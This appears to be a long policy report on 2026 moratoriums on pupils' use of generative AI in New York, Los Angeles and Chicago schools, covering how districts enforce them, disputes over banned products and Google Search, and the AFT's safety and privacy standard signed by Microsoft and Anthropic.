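The local technology industry was friendlier. Julie Samuels, the president of the trade group Tech:NYC, gave a supportive statement for the mayor's press release. She welcomed the high-school programmes and recommended expanding them "beyond one hour per week in the future". For younger pupils, she asked for guardrails that allow "age-appropriate learning", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any policy. The moratorium costs most of her members nothing, and she has a seat on the body that will advise on what replaces it.

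### Parents who wanted more

The coalition behind the petition, AI Moratorium for NYC Schools, had asked for a two-year moratorium covering every grade. The city adopted a one-year moratorium covering nine grades and the preschool years. David Monahan of Fairplay called this "a step in the right direction" that "raises serious concerns", and said it was not too late for the city to make it two years. When a reporter asked Mamdani why he had chosen one year, he said it gave the city time to evaluate the results, though a two-year moratorium would do that too.

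Clancy was much more negative. She said that the policy "does not significantly change the material conditions of children in NYC schools", because from third grade the screen limits are "easily ignored recommendations". She is right about the limits, since a school can keep its fifth-graders on laptops for two hours a day without breaking a rule. But the AI ban is binding, and Amira's reading tutor alone was used at 222 schools, according to the company. Lincoln Restler, a council member, said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to AI programs. The policy changes quite a lot for those families if the city enforces it.

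The pilots drew the sharpest criticism. In a statement quoted by K-12 Dive, the coalition objected that the pilots had no system for opting in or out, and accused the city of "treating our students as guinea pigs and unpaid beta testers". The city has since promised to notify families whose children take part, which is not the same as asking for their consent. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Council Member Carmen De La Rosa, who both chair technology committees, asked Samuels to postpone the pilots because the city had set no criteria for evaluating them, according to BK Reader's *Mixed Reactions About NYC’s New AI Ban in Schools*.

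Keri Rodrigues, whose National Parents Union had surveyed parents in the spring, objected to the process. She told Klein that the city had promised parents a voice, but that they "got a policy handed to them after the fact". Parents did comment in the spring, and the September policy was very likely a response to them, but the draft they saw was about teachers' work. The new rules for their children were completely different, and the city published them with eight days to go and no second round of comments. Her group's members might have objected, since most parents in its survey wanted schools to teach pupils to use AI.

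Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reported that education and technology experts expected principals and teachers to struggle to find the AI in their software and to police homework and essays. Tom Liam Lynch, who used to work on education technology for the city, had warned in August that schools would have to "scramble" if the guidance came out so close to the first day.

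### The coalition and the pilots by December

At the announcement, Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one". A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, educators, parents, elected officials, advocates, unions and experts would assess both the moratorium and the pilots.

In late November, almost three months into the school year, the city was still "forming" the coalition and had yet to launch a planned website, according to its policy page. At least two people had spoken in September as if they were already members, Julie Samuels and the state assembly member Robert Carroll, who has a bill similar to the city's policy. The coalition is due to publish its recommendations in April 2027, so if it starts work in December, it will have about four months to study a policy it was supposed to track for the whole year.

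Any high school could apply to join the pilots, and the city was deciding applications case by case. It does not seem to have published how many schools had applied or how many pupils had started. It was also still developing what it called a "limited evaluation plan", so Gonzalez and De La Rosa's September complaint was justified and still applied. Without a plan, the city may not collect the start-of-year test scores or writing samples it would need to show whether pupils improved.

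The moratorium is harder to evaluate than the pilots because it applies to every elementary and middle school at once, leaving no unaffected schools for comparison. The city could instead compare changes in reading scores between schools that used Amira in 2025–26 and lost it in September, and schools that never had it. To do this, it would need to know which schools actually used the program and for how long. The city surveyed schools about their software in the summer, but in September it refused to release the results and admitted that it had little hard data on how much AI its schools were using.

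## Los Angeles, Chicago and other districts, June to December 2026

Hours after New York announced its moratorium on 2 September, Los Angeles school board members learned that their own district had a stricter one. The Los Angeles Unified School District, the country's second largest, has about 378,000 pupils, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. It had blocked generative AI for all of them, including high-school students, on every district-owned laptop and tablet.

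The district had tried something similar before, blocking ChatGPT in December 2022, a month before New York did. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. By August 2023 the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was considering a more permissive policy, and in March 2024 the district launched its own AI-assisted learning platform, Ed.

### Los Angeles limits screens

The new restrictions began in April 2026, when the Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to have the district write a screen-time policy for the coming school year. *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reported on 24 April that the policy would set a maximum screen time for each grade, end pupils' use of devices through first grade, and stop pupils from using YouTube and other video sites on their own initiative.

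The board approved the limits in June, again unanimously. The district took devices away from the youngest pupils when the school year started and is phasing in the limits for older pupils.

The Los Angeles board had settled the main terms of its policy a month before Weingarten's speech, so the speech cannot have prompted it. The board also kept its own cut-off after she spoke. The AFT wanted no screens through second grade, while Los Angeles gives devices back in second grade. If either borrowed from the other, the union more likely borrowed from the board.

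In June the board also created a committee on generative AI, according to The LA Local, and put three of its seven members on it: Kelly Gonez, Nick Melvoin and Tanya Ortiz Franklin. Gonez wanted it to produce recommendations that the full board could vote on in 2027.

### The AI ban that the board had not voted on

The committee met for the first time on 2 September. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that the district's chief academic officer and its head of technology told members that generative AI was blocked for all pupils on district devices until further notice. Senior administrators had imposed the block on their own authority, in keeping with the June vote on screen time.

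That is a generous reading of the June vote. Limiting screens did not require the district to ban AI, because a class of sixteen-year-olds could use a chatbot for ten minutes and stay well within a daily screen limit.

Gonez had thought that the previous year's rule still applied. "Breaking news here in the committee," she said. The LA Local had also described that rule as "current district policy" in its preview of the meeting. Melvoin did not object to the ban, but he was uncomfortable because it "didn't really come from the board", and he wanted the district to publicise it. Publicising it would help teachers plan their lessons.

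The district confirmed the ban by email that evening. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that it would last for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviewed how schools use AI and what safeguards they need.

The ban still allows teachers to use AI on district devices. Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, said there was no policy yet on what pupils do with their own phones and computers. The district can track pupils' AI use on personal devices only while they are logged in to a school account.

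Under the old rule, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools when a teacher directed them to, once they had taken lessons in "digital citizenship" and reviewed the district's responsible-use policy. This was already close to the AFT's plan, so the pupils who lost access in 2026 were mostly teenagers, whom the union would have allowed to keep using the tools.

One argument for including teenagers came from Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in New York and member of a UFT caucus, who wanted her own city to restrict high schools more tightly. She told Mills Rodrigo that high-school students are "extremely vulnerable", because even adults lean on chatbots as free therapy. This is a good argument against letting a fifteen-year-old confide in a chatbot, but it does little to support the Los Angeles rule. A fifteen-year-old can still do that on a phone at night, while the district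 took away chatbots that teachers had chosen for lessons they were running.

### Parents who had already won

Parents from Schools Beyond Screens, a group that had campaigned for the screen limits, came to the September meeting to demand an AI moratorium and learned that they had one, so they had to change their speeches as they gave them. Bridie Lee, one of the group's leaders, put hers aside and said that the district "has made history again" and that "perhaps our work here is done".

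The ban probably isn't permanent. Administrators can lift it without a vote, and not all the board members on the committee want AI kept out for good. Ortiz Franklin said she looked forward to helpful uses, such as a tool to help parents understand the district's budget, which the ban would allow because it restricts only pupils. Opinion was more divided outside the meeting. EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found mixed reactions among education experts and students in October.

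The committee has moved slowly and does not seem to have recommended anything by early December. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) listed the committee's later meetings as 21 October, 9 December and three dates between January and April 2027. According to Yu's *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (2026), the district said in mid-November that it would survey parents, students and staff about how it should use AI. New York asked the public for comments in the spring before announcing its ban in September, whereas Los Angeles announced its ban first.

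The ban came under pressure in November, when Google said that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to its AI. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that Los Angeles first said it was reviewing the announcement. By the end of the month, Los Angeles had become the largest district to turn off Google's AI features, according to *LAUSD becomes the largest school district to join the fight* (Carrillo and Feng, 2026). The administrators' ban remained in place after its first serious test, although the board had still not voted on it.

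### The Chicago pledge

In Chicago, campaigners tried to get a ban through the school board election of 3 November 2026, when the city's voters chose all 21 members for the first time. Over the summer Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parents' advocacy group, had asked every candidate to sign a pledge. *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reports that 23 of the 45 candidates had signed by 1 September. The group's own scorecard, *CPS Board Candidates*, lists 24 signatures, one refusal and 21 candidates who had not answered.

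Those who signed promised four things:

- A three-year moratorium on generative AI, during which the district would write a policy with public input.
- A chief privacy officer, who would report to the head of the school system.
- Limits on screen time in every grade, with no individual devices before third grade.
- A ban on collecting biometric data, such as face scans and voiceprints, unless a disabled pupil's support plan requires it.

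The moratorium would apply to educators as well as pupils, Koumpilova reported. This makes it much stricter than the rules in New York and Los Angeles, or anything in the AFT's plan. Koumpilova's example of what the biometric ban would stop was literacy software that records children's voices. Amira's software has to hear a child read, so the ban could still restrict the company in Chicago after the three-year moratorium ended.

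"The risks of AI are absolutely outweighing the benefits right now," said Cassie Creswell, who runs Illinois Families. She also said people could learn all they need from "a low-tech education". The second claim is true, since most adults had one. But it is about pupils, and gives no reason to stop a teacher from using AI to translate a letter to a parent. Some candidates and district officials told Koumpilova that the pledge went too far because it would deny educators useful tools, and they have the better case on this point.

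Jessica Biggs, a former principal already on the board, won the presidency. She had 48% of the vote the morning after the election, according to Koumpilova (2026), in *Chicago Elects Jessica Biggs, Current School Board Member and Former Principal*. Hilario Dominguez, an organiser for the Chicago Teachers Union, an AFT affiliate, had 30%. He had signed the pledge on 3 August.

The union's own power was a big issue in the race, so the result does not show that voters opposed an AI ban. Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) reported that most of the apparent winners had the backing of pro-school-choice groups that oppose the union's influence. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many signers won seats, so it is unclear whether the new board has the 11 votes needed for a moratorium.

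### What Chicago's schools did in the meantime

Chicago's administrators had planned to give high-school students Google's Gemini chatbot through their Google Classroom accounts. In mid-August, before the election, teachers learned that the district had dropped the plan for the year, according to Eng (2026), in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*.

Illinois Families thanked the district for its "rapid reversal" and suggested that the group's campaign, then about two weeks old, had helped. Officials said they had made the decision in May. They said the district's AI committees had doubted that schools were ready, and that teachers at three schools had tried the chatbot first. If the officials are right, the parents' campaign came too late to influence the decision, and Weingarten's speech almost certainly did too, since she gave it four days before the end of May.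 The district also kept the option of turning Gemini on for individual schools.

At the same time, Chicago kept Amira, an AI tutor, for its elementary pupils. In August, six-year-olds there had an AI tutor while sixteen-year-olds had no chatbot, which was roughly the reverse of the AFT's plan. This makes some sense because a child using Amira still has to do the reading.

CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* reported that the district went further in November and blocked generative AI on student accounts, even though Google was threatening to cut off search for schools that disabled its AI. Students and adults protested outside Google's Chicago office, according to *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine* (Seminera, 2026).

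The board heard an update on 3 December. Kelleher (2026) reported in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* that Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, promised to filter AI summaries out of Google Search across the district after a week of testing. He had also begun looking at other search engines. The district was working on a policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, and would bring it to the board. The district said nothing about a moratorium. Any vote on one will probably be left to the new board, which takes over in January.

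One parent at that meeting, Jennifer Toure, wanted something much more modest than the pledge. She said she sometimes learned only from her children, who were in preschool and the primary grades, that they had watched TV or done a Khan Academy lesson at school. She wondered whether to cut their evening screen time on those days. She asked for openness with families and for policies "realistic for the world our children are growing up in".

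Macquline King, who runs the school system, answered that the district would have to work out with its "labor partners", mainly the Chicago Teachers Union, how to tell parents about screen time. Someone would have to record what each class watches, probably the teachers. Whether Chicago parents get this information may depend more on what the local union will agree to than on speeches by its national president.

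### Smaller districts, and those that kept AI

Sequeira (2026), in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*, reported that smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had taken "similar steps". This is weak evidence of a national wave of bans because Sequeira named no districts and gave no dates. Sequeira also included both districts that "blocked or limited" tools such as ChatGPT and some that allow approved platforms under a teacher's supervision. Some of the rules could be years old. Seattle, for example, blocked ChatGPT soon after New York first did.

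Most districts have not banned AI. Mills Rodrigo, who had surveyed district policies, said on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* that they mostly use a sliding scale. Many let pupils use AI only under monitoring until sixth grade, and then let them use approved tools unsupervised. These districts already allow monitored use in elementary school, which the AFT would allow only in later grades. They also give older pupils more freedom than the union, which wanted educators to supervise them.

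Some schools were still introducing chatbots in the autumn. Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) described students using the Gemini app for the first time. One educator, Martin, pointed out that nearly all of his students could already open it on their phones, and argued that the real difference was "who is learning to use AI". A colleague, Joyner, worried that teachers would lose "their creativity, their professional judgment". Martin's argument is reasonable for teenagers with phones, but it doesn't apply to most second-graders.

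Weingarten watched pupils at a Newark school use the Khanmigo chatbot just before her speech, and she used the school as an example of what was wrong. The district does not seem to have announced any change to the program in its elementary schools since May, and pupils at the school are probably still using the chatbot despite her advice.

### The rules side by side

| Measure | Pupils | What it restricts | Duration | Who decided | Did anyone cite the AFT? |
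|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles screen policy | All grades, with no devices through first grade | Screen time and pupils' own use of video sites | No known end date | School board, unanimously | No known mention, and the board ordered it before the speech |
| Los Angeles AI ban | All grades | Generative AI on district devices | 2026–27 school year | Senior administrators | No known mention |
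| Chicago AI block | Pupils with district accounts | Generative AI | Unclear | District officials | No known mention |
| Chicago pledge (not adopted) | All grades, and educators | Generative AI, individual devices before third grade, biometric data | Three years for AI | Candidates promised it, but the board has not voted | No known mention |
| Newark's use of Khanmigo | Grades 3 to 8 | Nothing, as pupils may use it | No known end date | District | Weingarten criticised it |

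The last column does not prove that the speech had no effect. Administrators in Los Angeles may have read it over the summer, and the Chicago pledge has the same third-grade cut-off for devices as the AFT's plan. But the campaigners pointed to other examples. Two days after the September announcements, Illinois Families published *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools*, asking "what about Chicago?" Schools Beyond Screens, the group that celebrated in Los Angeles, is a more direct link between the two cities. It has a Chicago branch, whose logo appears on the pledge's scorecard. Parents' groups had a network, a list of demands and, by September, two large districts to cite as models, so they had little need for the union.

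### Pupils with disabilities and English learners

Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools and now directs an education programme at the Aspen Institute, warned against bans that also remove useful tools. She told Walker that technology has "a lot of benefits" for pupils with special needs and those learning English, because it lets teachers add to a lesson. She did not reject the new policies but thought it was too early to judge any of them.

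A student who speaks no English, such as a ten-year-old who arrived from Honduras in October, cannot learn much by struggling with a text in which she recognises none of the words, though other students may learn more by working without help. A program that translates the text lets her take part in the lesson. Cognitive offloading is less of a worry here because the teacher wants her to think about the content, but the worry applies again in an English lesson, where she is meant to practise finding the words herself.

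A district can accept this argument and keep its ban by adding exceptions. New York's rule has exceptions for both groups. The Chicago pledge has one for disability, but only in its section on biometric data. Blume and Klein mention none in Los Angeles.

Federal special-education law gives disabled pupils there some protection. It requires districts to provide any assistive technology that a pupil's individual education plan calls for, so the administrators presumably have to allow those tools. English learners are less protected, because they have no such plan unless they also have a disability. A teacher in Los Angeles can still translate a worksheet with AI and print it, but a ten-year-old cannot use a generative AI translator on her school tablet to ask a question about it.

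## Whether schools can switch AI off

In Los Angeles, a web filter called Lightspeed enforces the AI ban on school Chromebooks, and a similar tool enforces it on tablets. District leaders told LAist that pupils cannot open any website or app that the filter classifies as AI. A pupil who needs a translation tool may therefore find that one works and another is blocked, depending on how the filter classifies each.

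Filtering is usually the quickest way to enforce a ban. A district can also change the settings on pupils' accounts, ask companies to turn off AI features, drop products that cannot comply, and leave the rest of the enforcement to teachers.

### Blocking websites

A filter checks each address a pupil tries to open and blocks it if it belongs to a forbidden category. This works well for a site like ChatGPT, which is only a chatbot. In Los Angeles the block is also tied to the pupil's school login, so it still applies if she signs in on a family laptop. She can avoid it by using her own account or a phone.

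Filters work poorly on sites that combine AI with other features. Klein (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that Canva, a design tool, uses generative AI to help with visuals and layouts. If a district blocks the whole site, students also can't use it for ordinary projects such as class posters.

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, a month after Los Angeles imposed its own block. By that May, David Banks, then the city's schools chancellor, was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential, according to Mills Rodrigo. The city later set up an AI policy office. We can learn little from the reversal about how well the block worked, because Banks changed his mind about whether pupils should have the technology.

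In 2023, pupils could get round the school network by using their phones. The state's phone ban now makes that harder during the school day. Parents are also much better organised, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to fight any attempt to lift the new restrictions. But in 2023 the city was blocking one new website, and AI has since spread into software that schools already use.

### The AI inside Google Search

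Districts manage their pupils' Google accounts and can turn some services off, which helps when AI comes with a product the school wants to keep. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot can appear when pupils search on school Chromebooks, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). When a reporter asked in September whether New York would disable Gemini, the city's education adviser, Ailish Brady, did not answer directly. Campaigners who had met city officials told Chalkbeat that the city would.

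Google Search itself now summarises results with generative AI by default and offers a separate "AI mode". Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated both "unacceptable" for children. Klein reported that in September Los Angeles was telling pupils not to interact with the summaries. That is hard for children to do because the summaries appear at the top of the page.

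Districts can restrict Google's AI for now: Los Angeles had turned off its AI features by the end of November, and Chicago promised in December to filter out the AI summaries. But on 3 November Google announced that Search and three Gemini products would be off on pupils' accounts until administrators enabled them. Chris Phillips of Google told The New York Times that pupils at schools that block AI would lose Search, according to EconoTimes' *Google Makes Search and Gemini Products Opt-In for K-12 Accounts*, which also noted that Google had given no rollout date. From 2027 schools can choose between two versions of Search, but both will include AI, according to Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI*.

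Google's explanation was that the two are "deeply integrated", as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*. That is hard to square with what happened in Los Angeles, which turned off the AI and was still using Search. Mamdani and other critics accused Google of trying to pressure schools into using AI, CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* reported. By 1 December the pushback from district leaders and policymakers was growing, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*

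*Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) described the new control as an on/off switch. An elementary school could probably leave it off without much trouble, since a teacher can give nine-year-olds a list of good websites. A high-school student writing a history paper would miss Google much more. Google's rule is therefore a bigger problem for Los Angeles, which bans AI in every grade, than it would be for a district that copied the AFT's plan.

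Even without the summaries, a search can lead to pages that AI wrote, with or without a label. No account setting removes those.

### A reading tutor and a maths program

When AI is part of a product that a school has bought, the district usually needs the company's help to remove it. On 2 September Brady said New York would require companies to turn off the AI in the roughly 38 products it had found, and would drop any product whose company could not do so. She expected the AI to be turned off in Amira and in products from the textbook publisher HMH.

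Magma Math, a digital maths program, shows why switching AI off can work. It gives pupils problems to solve and used to offer AI-written hints. The company turned off the hints but kept the problems, and New York City cleared the program on 5 October, according to 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports. The company also released the problems on paper.

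AI is not an optional part of Amira's reading tutor. Without it, a school would have only passages on a screen, and it could buy books for less. Amira said in September that it had asked the city what the policy meant for its product. By late October, the city had decided that the tutor could not work without AI and had banned it outright, 商傳媒 reported.

The decision on Amira is not clear-cut, because the moratorium covers only generative AI. Samuels' note to families, which is the city's policy page, defines generative AI as software that makes something new when a user asks. Recognising that a child has misread "horse" as "house" does not fit that definition, but generating a spoken reply might. A version of Amira that only listened and played recorded corrections might therefore comply. The city does not seem to have published its reasoning.

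### The disputed list

The city did not name the 38 products when it announced the ban. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) says its reporters obtained the list after more than a month of requests and then contacted the company behind every product. Several companies said they did not use the kind of AI the city had banned and did not know why they were on the list. A few had already turned off their AI and received permission to continue.

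These are some of the products, with their status in late October:

| Product | What it does | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma Math | Sets maths problems | Turned off AI hints | Cleared |
| All In Learning | Assesses pupils | Turned off AI scoring | Cleared, and used in more than 100 schools |
| Amira | Listens to children read | Asked the city for clarity | Banned |
| Teaching assistant chatbot | Built by the city with Microsoft and used in six schools | None needed, as the city owned it | Switched off |
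| Wordly | Translates for English learners | Says it uses no generative AI | On the list |
| Read180 and Arriba la Lectura | HMH reading programmes | HMH says they have no student-facing AI | On the list |

HMH had also told Chalkbeat in September that Into Reading, its elementary reading curriculum, had no student-facing AI. This matters to many more schools than Magma Math's hints do, because Into Reading is the most popular of the three reading programmes the city requires schools to choose from. The Education Department said it was restricting features, not necessarily whole products, and was working with companies to find out what they could disable. Schools therefore did not necessarily have to stop using a product on the list.

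Wordly's listing is harder to explain. The company says its translator is not generative, but even if it is, the city exempts tools that English learners need. The city may have listed Wordly because other pupils could use it too, but a teacher with a newly arrived pupil who is learning English needs to know whether she may use it.

Leonie Haimson, who started the petition for a two-year moratorium, warned against trusting companies' accounts of the AI in their products, according to 商傳媒. She wanted the city to review products more thoroughly and openly. She is right that a company that could lose a contract is a poor judge of its own product. The city could settle many of these disputes by publishing the exact feature it objected to in each product.

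Dropping a product is the surest way to remove its AI, but teachers then need a replacement. Districts in New Mexico faced this problem in August, for different reasons. The superintendent in Los Alamos said that her schools would pause Amira until concerns about its security and accuracy were resolved, Education Week reported. Santa Fe planned to use i-Ready if the state gave it no direction by 14 August. It already used i-Ready for maths assessments, and the program does not record children's voices. Santa Fe was replacing a test, which is easier than replacing a tutor. A New York school that used Amira for daily practice would have to find adults to listen to each child read, or accept less practice.

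### What the list leaves out

The 38 products all had citywide contracts. New York's principals can also make smaller purchases directly from companies, so a school may be using AI that the central office has never examined. When a reporter asked Mamdani whether the city now had a list of the AI products in its schools, he said it had catalogued the ones it was discontinuing and the five it was allowing in high schools. That list leaves out any product the city has not examined.

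Companies also add AI to products that schools already have. Chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledged this in a September interview with the radio station WNYC, according to Gould, and said that companies updating their products "absolutely must communicate that to us". The city's extra checks apply to new purchase requests, so they don't cover automatic updates. Unless its contract requires advance notice, a district may first learn about a new chatbot from a student.

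Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor who studies AI, doubts that a district can simply turn off generative AI across whole schools. He told Klein that it is "hard to disentangle" from older software. Some predictive text on phones and in email now uses generative AI, though it did not in the past. He thinks districts announcing a "ban" probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a maths problem for the pupil. He expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" with everything else.

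This describes New York's problem with Wordly well. Even the word "chatbot" is in dispute. According to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, Mamdani said at the announcement that none of the five high-school pilot programs were chatbots, but Gould reported a week later that some include chatbots to help with reading, maths and grammar.

Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise compared banning AI in school software to asking someone to remove added sugar from their food. "It is everywhere," he told K-12 Dive. But people do cut down on added sugar with the help of labels that the law requires, and schools have no such label for AI.

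Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium, called it "a lazy argument" to say that AI is in everything, so schools should not try to ban it. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Magma Math and All In Learning both changed their products within weeks, which supports her view. But New York is the largest school district in the country, and a company might not do the same for a district with three schools.

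Meg Leta Jones, the Georgetown researcher, also thinks districts can turn off the most troubling features. She hopes the moratoriums will lead to ideas for building safe products for schools, though she would rather see individual schools or communities decide than a huge district. That might suit parents better, but it would make enforcement harder, because a single school has little power over a software company and probably has no one assigned to look for hidden AI.

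A ban that removes ChatGPT and Amira but misses some predictive text still achieves most of what the AFT wanted, because a program that finishes the word "tomorrow" does little of a child's thinking for her.

### Classrooms and homework

Teachers have to catch whatever the filters and contracts miss. They can see a chatbot on a pupil's screen, but they may not know that a familiar program has started using AI. In New York, they can check an online portal to see whether the city has approved a tool, but they would also need to know which of the tool's features pupils may use.

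Pupils who break the rules face the same consequences as for plagiarism, which range from a meeting with their parents to suspension. Teachers told Gould that AI use in homework and papers is widespread but hard to prove, and some said the city's guidance on discipline was not clear enough. Samuels promised to work with schools on better "detection mechanisms".

Classroom bans don't stop pupils from using AI for homework, which Tech Brew called the "elephant in the room". The problem is older than ChatGPT. Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former maths teacher, recalled at New York's announcement that pupils in the late 2010s could photograph a problem with an app called Photomath and get a worked solution. Teachers had no guidance on that either. They can have pupils write essays or solve problems on paper in class, but this leaves less time for teaching.

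After-school programmes are another gap. Outside groups that teach in New York's schools during school hours must follow the AI policy. The city has promised matching guidance for after-school programmes.

Young children are the easiest group to keep away from AI, because a school can choose not to give them devices. New York has done this through second grade and Los Angeles through first grade. The AFT's proposed screen rule would therefore do most of what its AI rule is meant to do in the earliest grades. Enforcement gets difficult from third grade, when children have laptops and can type a question into a search engine. Homework is less of a worry at that age than in high school, where pupils write long essays at home.

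### Evidence from the autumn

Very little evidence exists yet on whether schools are obeying the bans. Neither New York nor Los Angeles seems to have published an audit or a count of violations, and systematic surveys of teachers since the bans began are hard to find. The best evidence comes from the companies that turned features off in New York, but it doesn't cover how pupils use the products.

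The Los Angeles school district could soon know more about how pupils use apps. Douglas Le, its interim chief information officer, said that Lightspeed can record how long pupils use each app "to the second", and that families, teachers and the board would eventually be able to see the data. These records could show that a fourth-grader spent twelve minutes in Canva, but they might not show whether she designed her poster herself or had AI do it.

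## The contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, September to November 2026

The AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools, which both Microsoft and Anthropic had signed by mid-November, includes a promise to warn districts about new chatbots in advance. A district with this kind of promise in its contract is less likely to learn about a new chatbot from a student. The standard grew out of point 7 of the AFT's plan, the "gold standard for safety and privacy".

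The Standard limits what a company may do with data, and how its products may behave, once a school has chosen to use them. It does not ban AI in elementary schools or in later grades, so a district could give every second-grader a chatbot without breaking any of the Standard's ten principles.

### From a demand to two signatures

In May the companies had agreed to the union's terms only "in principle". According to the AFT, "months of intense negotiations" followed. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Weingarten signed Microsoft's agreement on Labor Day, 7 September, and announced it in New York two days later. Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November, according to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026).

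The union has a better claim to credit for these contracts than for any district's ban, because its own Academy negotiated the text. The speech probably mattered less, because the companies had already accepted the outline when Weingarten spoke, and she had wanted "digital agreements" with them since at least July 2025.

In May, Weingarten wanted companies that could not meet the Standard to be ineligible to serve K-12 education. The signed text makes them ineligible only "to serve the Academy", which trains teachers and runs no schools. This narrower penalty is more realistic, because the AFT had no power to impose the wider one, but a company that refuses to sign can still sell to all 13,000 districts.

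### The ten principles

Microsoft's signed copy of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is 31 pages long, including the addenda. These are the main duties it places on the company, with the main limit on each:

| Principle | What the company must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | Never train or improve AI models on pupils' or educators' data | May use the data for safety tools |
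| 2. Collection | Collect only what the product needs, with no keystroke logging, face recognition or voiceprints | A district can approve exceptions in writing |
| 3. Ownership | Treat the data as the district's and pupils' property, and delete it when told to | Has up to 180 days to delete it |
| 4. Human oversight | Allow people to review the AI's decisions, and offer no companion features | The list of forbidden uses binds only the Academy's teaching |
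| 5. Accountability | Hold outside certificates, report breaches within 72 hours and fix violations | Gets a "reasonable" time to fix them |
| 6. Security | Encrypt data, restrict staff access and pay for yearly security tests | Results go to the Academy, in confidence |
| 7. Families | Publish a plain-language guide and answers to common questions | Parents' consent is not part of it |
| 8. Equity | Make products accessible and fund an independent study of them | Only the Academy or the AFT can enforce the study |
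| 9. New features | Give notice of major changes and let districts control them | No fixed notice period |
| 10. Afterwards | Never train on the data or sell it, even when the contract is over | Some other duties can lapse |

Principle 1 is the strongest part. It covers prompts, uploaded files and anything derived from them, including data the company collected before signing. It never expires, and it still applies if pupils' names are removed. The exception lets Microsoft use data to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming or hacking, and to improve the detection tools. A senior officer must confirm in writing each year that the company has followed the rule, but only if the Academy asks.

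Some teachers may object to Principle 3, which says that all the data, including every file and prompt, "belongs exclusively to the EDU Customer and its students". The customer is usually the district, and the data includes whatever educators generate while using the product. Read literally, the clause means that a lesson plan a teacher writes with a covered tool belongs to her employer. That is an odd thing for a teachers' union to sign, especially as point 6 of the AFT's plan asked for protection of intellectual property. The clause is presumably there to keep the company from claiming teachers' work, and employers often own such material anyway.

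Principle 4 requires products to allow for "meaningful human review or prior approval" before AI decides anything for educators or pupils. It then lists forbidden uses, including grading without review, automated discipline, placement in special education, and emotional assessment. The Academy promises to teach educators to avoid these uses, but Microsoft does not promise to build products that block them. New York City's rule against grading with AI is stricter, and the city can enforce it because it employs the teachers.

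The same principle lets a district turn products on or off by grade, age and purpose. A district could use those controls to carry out the AFT's elementary ban.

The contract bars Microsoft from offering companion features designed to build emotional attachment, simulate friendship or draw out sensitive information. The ban has no age limit, so within covered products it is stricter than the AFT's own rule, which guarantees a ban only until age 16. It does not cover the companion apps on a teenager's phone. It also applies only to features designed for those purposes, so Microsoft would not necessarily break the rule if a lonely twelve-year-old grew attached to an ordinary maths helper.

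The company must tell the district within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed or reasonably suspected data breach, but it does not have to tell families. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, described the duty to report breaches as permanent, but the text limits it, and does so inconsistently. The duty lasts as long as the company can access the data under Principle 9, but under Principle 10 it ends two years after the contract, or earlier if the company no longer holds any data.

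The audits in Principle 5 are mostly certificates from outside assessors who checked a company's security and privacy practices. The Academy can ask to see the reports. Microsoft does not yet have ISO 42001, the certificate for managing AI, and aims to get it by 31 December 2027, almost 16 months into a two-year agreement. Districts get no general right to send in their own auditors.

Principle 7 is titled "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families", but its text is about giving families information. Microsoft's guide for families is due by 6 December, 90 days after the signing. Principle 2 requires consent for children under 13 where the law does, and leaves the district to collect it if the company only processes data on the district's behalf. Jones and Beam had complained that the AFT's ten points gave parents no real say over AI in school, and they could make the same complaint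 about the Standard.

Principle 8 requires the company to pay, within a year, for a peer-reviewed study of how AI products work for different groups of pupils. The company cannot choose the researchers or influence what they publish. That is sensible, but in May the AFT had wanted research that the industry did not pay for. The study does not have to measure learning, and none of the ten principles requires a company to show that its product helps children learn.

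Principle 9 would have helped New York City with automatic software updates. Under it, a company may not switch on a feature that collects new kinds of data, or acts on a user's behalf, without giving notice and letting the district control the feature. The Academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", but the principle leaves the timing to each district's agreement.

### Who has to ask, and who can sue

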